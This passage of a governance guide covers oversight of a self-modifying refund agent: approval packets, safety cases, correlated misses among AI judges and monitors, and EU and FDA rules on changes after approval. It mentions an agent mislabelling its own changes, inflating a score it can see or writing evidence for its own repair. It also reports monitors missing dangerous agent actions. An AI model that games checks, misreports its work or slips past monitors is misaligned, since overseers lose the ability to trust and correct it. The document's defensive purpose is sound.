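| Who can stop it | Anyone on duty in customer service; only the approver can restart it |
| Valid | 1 January to 31 March 2027; after that, complaints go to the staff unless both people sign again |
| Earlier review | A new tool, model or data source; a data leak; 10 wrong refunds in a week; a new owner or approver |

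The owner should work out the total loss they could be accepting. A loss of 2,000 euros a day would come to 180,000 euros if nobody noticed the fault for the full 90 days. An owner who would accept the daily loss but not the total needs a lower cap or a weekly check of refunds.

### Changes that always need a person

Few people could review a rewrite carefully every night for months. The approver can instead approve a class of changes in advance, such as new wording in a skill file, and let the promotion gate decide on each one. This is separate from approving single actions, such as the refund for the torn coat. The following changes should always go to the approver:

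- a credential, tool, data source or group of customers that the agent didn't have before
- a new kind of action that nobody can reverse, such as sending a customer's details to a courier
- any edit to the caps, the grader, the test complaints, the promotion gate or the logs
- a new model, or a supplier's update to the current one
- a change to how the nightly job learns

A program outside the agent has to sort the changes by comparing files and permissions. If the agent labelled its own changes, it might describe a credential with broader access as a small tool repair.

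*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Whenever the model version, harness or permissions change, the agent must pass the tests again before it can add code to the product. Until then, it may only propose code. After a model update, the shop could similarly let its agent draft refunds and have staff issue them.

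### What the approver reads before signing

The approver should receive a short packet containing:

1. the exact version, with a list of changes that a program made by comparing the files
2. each safety claim, with its pass mark, the result and the name of whoever ran the test
3. the failures, any runs that the testers discarded, and the number of candidates they tried
4. objections that nobody has answered yet
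5. the result of the rollback rehearsal, and the effects that a rollback can't undo

Reviewers should read the agent's explanation last. At RobotCorp, reviewers of safety-relevant code first read it without the agent's explanation, and the engineer who gave the agent the task can't review the result. Barrett and colleagues propose a trial to test whether reviewers who see the explanation catch fewer faults.

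*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives each claim one of four statuses and requires testers to set the pass mark before the test. An invented packet for the refund agent might include these claims:

| Claim | Pass mark | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay out more than 2,000 euros a day | Every listed route refuses the excess | All refused | Supported, for those routes |
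| Attacks win a refund at most 0.1% of the time | Upper limit of 0.1%, with 95% confidence | No successes in 300 attempts, so an upper limit of 1% | Unresolved |
| The agent never shows a customer someone else's order | No disclosures | One disclosure in testing | Refuted |
| Hostile web pages can't take over the agent's screen | None set | The agent doesn't operate a screen | Not applicable |

The approver has to refuse this version because of the third claim. The second is easier to misread, because 300 failed red-team attempts sound reassuring but are only about a tenth of what a limit of 0.1% would require. The shop should choose the limit based on the risk it can tolerate, not on how many attempts it can run.

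An approver can also sign a good packet without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to write statements of what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The head of finance doesn't need to know how the sandbox works, but does need to know which claims would fail if it leaked. The researchers also designed tests for decision-makers, such as planting an error in the safety case to see whether they find it. They haven't yet tried these tests on anyone, though writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding.

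### When several passes count as one

A packet with ten passed tests may contain much less evidence than it seems to, because one mistake can affect several tests. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this with 560 dangerous agent actions that a safety check should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their mistakes were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent.

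Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(share that all layers miss) / ln(g)

g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2. Adding a second judge therefore helped much less than adding a different kind of check.

A check's score when tested alone doesn't show how much it adds to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth but stopped nothing that groups of three judges had let through. These results don't cover attackers who adapt to the checks. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection they weren't written for.

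More judges don't solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes. They also give a formula for the chance that a fault escapes k reviewers who share a weakness:

P = γ + (1 − γ)q^k

Here, γ is the chance that the shared weakness hides the fault from everyone, and q is each reviewer's chance of missing it otherwise. Suppose γ is 2% and q is 10%. A bad rewrite gets past one reviewer 11.8% of the time, past two 3.0%, and past three 2.1%. Even with ten reviewers, the figure stays at about 2%. *SAGE* (2026) proves a similar limit for layers of safety checks.

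One source of shared error is using the same model for several jobs. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes a model that writes a skill, works out what the skill should do, invents the examples and judges the results. If the model misunderstands the goal, that misunderstanding can make every result look good.

Separate authors may still make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs that people wrote independently to one specification failed together far more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that a repeat of the experiment, with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models, also found many shared failures. Some cases are harder for everyone, and Yang couldn't establish how much of the overlap between judges came from this difficulty. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%.

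The shop's holdout test, its comparison with the incumbent and its check on the AI judge all depend on what the staff think the right answer is. If the staff wrongly believe that the shop owes customers nothing once a courier has marked their parcels "delivered", a version that refuses all of those customers could pass all three tests.

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, counts sources that share labels as one source. In 456 recorded runs of a telecoms agent, a monitor and the benchmark's own scoring both flagged 161 runs, when 93 would be expected if they were independent. Huang attributes the overlap to shared labels.

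The benchmark's scoring flagged 231 runs, and three other methods raised the total to 407. In one run that the benchmark counted as a success, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended but restored the line anyway. None of the methods flagged the other 49 runs, but Huang doesn't treat this as evidence that the agent followed the rules in them.

The owner should therefore take any two passes and ask what single mistake could have produced both. The limit on daily losses depends on the payment service, so errors in the staff's answers don't affect it, but the claim that the agent treats customers fairly depends almost entirely on those answers. Having someone outside the shop mark 50 complaints again might support that claim more than having the staff mark another 1,000.

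### Trying to defeat the safety case

A team that needs a signature on its safety case has a reason to collect favourable evidence, for example by choosing tests that the agent will pass. Barrett and colleagues favour safety cases but warn that a very polished one may be coherent only because its writers ignored or suppressed facts. One warning sign is a case that is coherent only because its writers narrowed what it covers.

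Their own example may have this fault. The RobotCorp case leaves harm from human malice to a separate safety case. When the researchers compared it with British guidance on employees who turn against their company, they noticed it didn't consider an AI helping a malicious person get into the company's systems. They accept that in a real project this omission might show the team had chosen the wrong risks. Yet they wrote "None identified" where the case should list signs of this kind of false coherence.

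A good test of favourable evidence is whether each result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applied this test and found only weak support for the stronger claims about what the model couldn't do in real use. It also noted that the pieces of evidence overlapped.

The shop can apply the same test to a replay of old attacks. If a secure version would pass 99% of the time and an insecure one 90%, a pass multiplies the odds that the version is secure by only 1.1.

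In safety engineering, a "defeater" is a reason a claim or argument might fail. A team that writes defeaters down and has someone try to show that they hold has a reason to look for unfavourable evidence as well as favourable. The RobotCorp case lists 18, with the status and severity of each. One is that the agent may act faster than its overseers can respond. Another is that two important claims rest on the same evaluation method. A third is that nobody had derived the case's main target, a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months.

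The researchers also withdrew an assumption from DeepMind's case, that oversight which works on human employees works equally well on AI. No measurement could have shown it to be false. They replaced it with a measurable claim about the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that RobotCorp's checks must catch. The problems they found also changed the decision RobotCorp would make, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. The shop's approver has similar options, such as keeping a candidate in shadow mode for another month.

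The shop's own list might begin like this:

| Claim | Defeater | Who tries to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay out more than 2,000 euros a day | It can reach money without using the payment service | The payments engineer, working from the agent's account |
| The candidate handles more complaints correctly | The staff's agreed answers are wrong | An outside adviser, who marks 50 complaints without seeing those answers |
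| The approver would notice a bad release | The approver signs without reading | A tester, who plants an error in a practice packet |

A team could still list only the defeaters it knows it can answer, so people outside the team should be able to add to the list. The shop could also pay its outside specialist a bonus for each defeater that holds up. Barrett and colleagues showed in a trial that the method can reveal gaps in a safety case. They had not yet gathered evidence for RobotCorp's new controls, so the trial doesn't establish that the method leads to safer releases.

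### What official guidance recommends

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that people remain accountable for what agents do. It recommends that organisations define who is responsible for what, both internally and with outside suppliers. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. Singapore launched the framework in January 2026, and the law firm Baker McKenzie reports that an update on 20 May added advice on other companies' agents and on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily (*Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

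Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are more cautious. Their joint guidance of 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. In one of its scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on old permission decisions after an attacker takes over one of its components, and the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. In another, a company checks a purchasing agent's permissions only at deployment, and an attacker later uses those permissions to approve payments.

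The refund agent may not meet this standard. Refunds of up to 50 euros under a daily cap look low-risk, but the agent also reads customers' addresses and order histories and rewrites its own tools. An owner who followed the agencies' advice might start with an agent that only drafts replies, then add refunds and self-modification later, with a separate approval for each.

These documents are guidance and don't themselves create legal duties for the shop. Its duties under laws such as the EU AI Act depend partly on how the law classifies the agent and the changes it makes to itself.

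## Machine-readable records: linking the evidence to a governance framework

The agent may write another version the night after the approver signs a release, and some of the test results in the packet won't apply to the new version. A small team can't check every result by hand each morning. Software can do much of this checking with the governance report, the last layer on Tangle's list. The report is a structured file that links each requirement of a chosen framework to the control that meets it, and each control to its tests, with their results, dates, owner and the versions tested.

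### One control and one overnight edit

Suppose the shop links its 50-euro limit to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In YAML, a plain-text format that people and programs can both read, the entry might look like this:

```yaml
requirement: EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight)
control: refunds above 50 euros wait for a person
owner: head of customer service
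tests:
  - id: T1
    check: payment service refuses an unapproved 50.01 euros
    result: pass
    date: 2027-01-12
    depends_on:
      payment_rules: v12
  - id: T2
    check: refund tool sends the refused request to the staff
    result: pass
    date: 2027-01-12
    depends_on:
      payment_rules: v12
      refund_wrapper: 7c1e
```

The code 7c1e is the start of a fingerprint, a string that a program calculates from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the fingerprint changes too. Suppose the nightly job rewrites the refund wrapper to make it faster:

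1. A program outside the agent calculates the new wrapper's fingerprint, b940, and looks up every test that depends on the wrapper.
2. It marks T2 as stale for the candidate, because T2 ran on 7c1e. T1 is still current, because the payment rules haven't changed.
3. The promotion gate holds the candidate back while a required test is stale. The incumbent keeps running, since its own entries still match.
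4. The evaluation service runs T2 on the candidate. The new wrapper mistakes the refusal for a temporary fault, retries the payment a few times and gives up, so the request never reaches the staff.
5. The service adds a failed result for b940, and the gate rejects the candidate. The old result stays in the file as evidence about the incumbent.

Without T2, the shop would not have overpaid anyone, but the customer with the torn coat would never have received an answer.

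This works only if the lists of dependencies are complete. A rewritten skill file could tell the agent to split an 80-euro refund into two payments, and both tests would still count as current because neither lists the skill files. The safest rule is that any change to a prompt or skill makes every test of the agent's decisions stale, while tests that cover only the payment service remain current. Gong and colleagues count a system's evaluators and updaters as part of its configuration if they can change, so the shop should also list the versions of the judge's model and the nightly job.

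The validity of one system's tests can also depend on another system. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes an imaginary hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, because its maker validated it on the old scores. If the alarm system's record listed only its own version, all its tests would still appear current.

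### Formats for controls and arguments

The shop could invent its own format, but auditors and suppliers can more easily read a shared one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) for this purpose. Iorga and Nguyen (2025), in *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL*, list seven released models, each for a different kind of document:

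| OSCAL model | What it holds | What the shop might put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | Requirements, each with a stable identifier | The articles of the AI Act |
| Profile | A selection from one or more catalogs | The articles the shop has chosen to follow |
| Component definition | The controls that a product offers | The payment service's refund limits |
| System security plan | How a system meets each requirement | The settings for the 50-euro limit |
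| Assessment plan | The tests to run | T1 and T2 |
| Assessment results | What the tests found | The failed result for b940 |
| Plan of action and milestones | Open problems and deadlines | A repair to the new wrapper |

Users can write these documents in XML, JSON or YAML and convert between them without losing data. In December 2025, NIST was also developing a model for mapping requirements in one catalog to those in another, which would let the shop run a test once and report the result under two frameworks.

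Organizations use OSCAL mainly for cybersecurity. According to MeriTalk, the US Department of Veterans Affairs says it was the first federal agency to submit a security plan in the format, well before a July 2026 deadline. The latest release in NIST's *OSCAL Blog Posts*, version 1.2.3, fixes security problems and leaves OSCAL's data models unchanged. The same page describes a compliance tool from the company Container Solutions that feeds evidence directly into each control's record and creates a new risk entry when evidence fails. The shop needs something similar, but it may have to write its own catalog, because the NIST catalogs that Iorga and Nguyen list cover security and don't include NIST's framework for AI. The format isn't limited to security, since speakers at a September workshop used it for requirements on accessibility and voting hardware.

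OSCAL can record that T1 passed, but it has no dedicated model for the argument that T1 and several other results together limit the shop's losses to 2,000 euros a day. The Object Management Group's standard for such arguments, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), represents claims, evidence and the reasoning between them as linked objects. An author can mark a claim as assumed, needing support or defeated. If the payments engineer finds a route to money outside the payment service, the shop can mark the claim "there is no other route" as defeated, and a program can follow the links to every claim that relied on it. The shop could use OSCAL for its controls and tests, and SACM for the argument that connects them.

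Tools for agents offer simpler reports. Tangle says its evaluation package (version 0.34.1 in June 2026) produces one report for NIST's AI framework, one for the EU AI Act, and one in the style of SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle customers' data. It builds them from traces, outcomes, datasets, red-team results and judge calibration. Tangle's description doesn't mention OSCAL or SACM, so a buyer should check whether other software can read the reports. Lee and colleagues propose a fuller system in which one tool updates the safety case after each round of tests, another helps outsiders check it, and a registry keeps the approved versions.

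### The ten layers and two frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has four functions. As Tangle summarises them, "govern" sets owners and policy; "map" classifies the use, data and authority; "measure" covers tests and audits; and "manage" covers blocking, repair, monitoring and response. The AI Act is law, but most of the articles in the table apply only to high-risk systems. The refund agent probably isn't one, because customer refunds aren't in any of the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The matches in the table are an unofficial reading of the two documents.

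| Layer | NIST function | AI Act articles | What the Act leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Govern | 14, 17 | Little: it requires human oversight and clear responsibilities |
| Scope | Map | 9, 11 | Spending caps |
| Action policy | Manage | 9, 14 | Rules for each type of action |
| Isolation | Manage | 15 | Sandboxes by name; it requires cybersecurity in general |
| Data boundary | Map, manage | 10 | Limits on keeping and mixing customers' data, which privacy law covers |
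| Eval boundary | Measure | 9, 15 | Hidden tests, planted markers and independent judges |
| Red team | Measure | 15 | Attack tests by name; it requires resistance to attacks |
| Promotion | Manage | 17, 43 | A gain over the current version |
| Monitoring | Measure, manage | 12, 72, 73 | Little: it requires logs, monitoring and reports of serious incidents |
| Governance report | Govern | 11 | A machine-readable format |

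The eval boundary has the weakest legal basis of the ten. Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and thresholds set in advance, but the Act doesn't explicitly prohibit an optimiser from seeing the test tasks. A self-modifying agent could satisfy the wording of the Act with a score it had learned to inflate.

There are also requirements that none of the ten layers clearly meets:

- Customers must learn that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious (Article 50). This applies to the refund agent even though it isn't high-risk.
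- Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI (Article 4).
- Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias (Article 10), and some organisations that use such systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights (Article 27).
- Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs (Article 15).
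- NIST's framework recommends a plan for retiring a system safely.

Feedback loops are a risk for the shop, whatever the law requires. If the agent wrongly refuses customers and they give up, the nightly job may count their silence as a sign that the refusals were right. The shop could test for this by having staff call a random sample of customers who didn't write back.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, fits some layers well because it has controls for roles, the origin of data, testing, monitoring and event logs. Auditors can certify a company's management system against it, but the certificate doesn't show that any particular version of an agent is safe. Singapore's framework for agents matches the action policy more closely because it recommends approval before irreversible actions.

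### Changes after approval under the EU AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies the Act's high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then mostly stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. The Act's preamble treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification".

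A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. It must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. *Recital 128* of the Act gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

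Suppose the shop builds a second self-modifying agent to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Overnight, the agent could add tools, adopt prompts that unlock new capabilities, or alter its safeguards. Schnurr lists all three among the changes that may affect compliance.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The preamble describes this learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions, which could include rewriting skill files.

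The shop can't list next month's skill files, but it could specify which files may change, which tests every change must pass, and how far accuracy may vary between groups of applicants. Schnurr gives this approach some support, writing that changes from learning may qualify if the provider anticipated them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment. Providers can also choose how broadly to define the first assessment. It is still uncertain whether authorities will accept a range of changes instead of a list. According to its *Article 96* page, the European Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification, but Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026.

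A new assessment may be less of a burden than it sounds. For hiring and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. Schnurr also cites EU product guidance that lets makers skip tests on aspects a modification doesn't affect. Good dependency records would help the shop see which tests it can skip. A change to a database connection might affect three tests, but a rewritten paragraph on how to judge applicants could affect nearly all of them.

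If the shop decided to use its refund agent to screen applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. But Schnurr points out that an agent with broad access to a company's systems might begin to contribute to such a purpose on its own, without anyone choosing it, and that the Act's rule on changed purposes doesn't suit this case. A fixed list of tools and data sources makes this less likely and gives the shop a record of what it intended.

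### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for medical devices. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts, which the shop could fill in for one kind of edit:

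1. The planned changes: new wording in the lost-parcel skill, up to 2,000 characters, with no new tools or permissions.
2. The method for developing, testing and releasing them: the promotion gate, with its pass marks and a fresh set of complaints.
3. An assessment of their effects: the agent might become too generous or too strict, and the daily cap limits only the cost of generosity.

These plans can cover updates that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. The law also guards against gradual decline. The FDA explains that a maker seeking clearance by comparing a new device with an older one that has such a plan must use the version of the older device that predates any changes under the plan. The fixed reference version in the shop's promotion gate has the same purpose.

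The plans work best for narrow changes. The FDA's 2023 draft guidance recommended that they cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate (Sidley, 2023, *New U.S. FDA Draft Guidance Outlines Path To Faster Modification*). New wording in one skill might qualify. A tool that the agent invents to guess from purchase histories which customers are lying would not, because nobody could have planned its tests or assessed its effects beforehand. Some modifications still need a new submission under the final guidance (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

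Experience with these plans is also limited. Most makers of AI-enabled devices don't use them, according to a research letter described in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Medical AI is usually much narrower than a general agent, so the FDA's procedure is better evidence that a regulator can approve a bounded set of changes than that it can approve open-ended self-modification.

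Neither regime requires the shop to write such a plan for refunds, but one would be useful. The nightly job could make changes inside the plan once they passed the gate, and the approver would treat any other change as a new system. If the agent often proposed useful changes outside the plan, the shop could widen the plan after testing them.

### Complete records and good evidence

Automation makes these checks fast enough to run every night. It also makes incidents easier to trace. If staff discover that T2 was faulty, a program can list within seconds every release that relied on it. Iorga and Nguyen also promise faster, cheaper and more accurate audits, but they offer no measurements, and NIST has an interest in promoting its own format.

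The main objection is that the software can confirm that a result exists, is recent and belongs to the right version, but not that the test was good. Suppose the evidence for the accuracy requirement is a passed test that used five complaints and a judge that accepts half of all bad replies. The file would still be complete, and if six requirements were linked to that test, the report would show six passes based on one poor piece of evidence. Requiring a complete file for every release also gives the shop's staff a reason to attach whatever result fills the gap.

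This objection is serious, but the file is still useful. If the recorded dependencies are complete, software can reliably find missing or stale results. Such a result is a good reason to stop a release, though finding none is a much weaker reason to approve it.

The shop can also record the pass mark, the number of cases and the margin of error in each entry, so that a program can reject results that are too weak, such as the 300 failed attacks in the approver's packet. The program can also flag requirements that all depend on one test. A person still has to judge whether the attacks resembled those of real scammers, so someone should read the evidence behind a few randomly chosen passes each month.

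Iorga and Nguyen imagine an AI agent that detects when a configuration change has invalidated some controls, updates the assessment results, recommends or even makes a repair, revises the security plan and starts a new assessment. If the refund agent did this, it would be writing the evidence that its own repair worked, so the file needs the same protection as the grader and the logs. A separate model could still look for gaps. NIST describes a tool, ComplySyncATO, that uses AI to evaluate written descriptions of controls and point out what is missing, while people continue to manage the risk.
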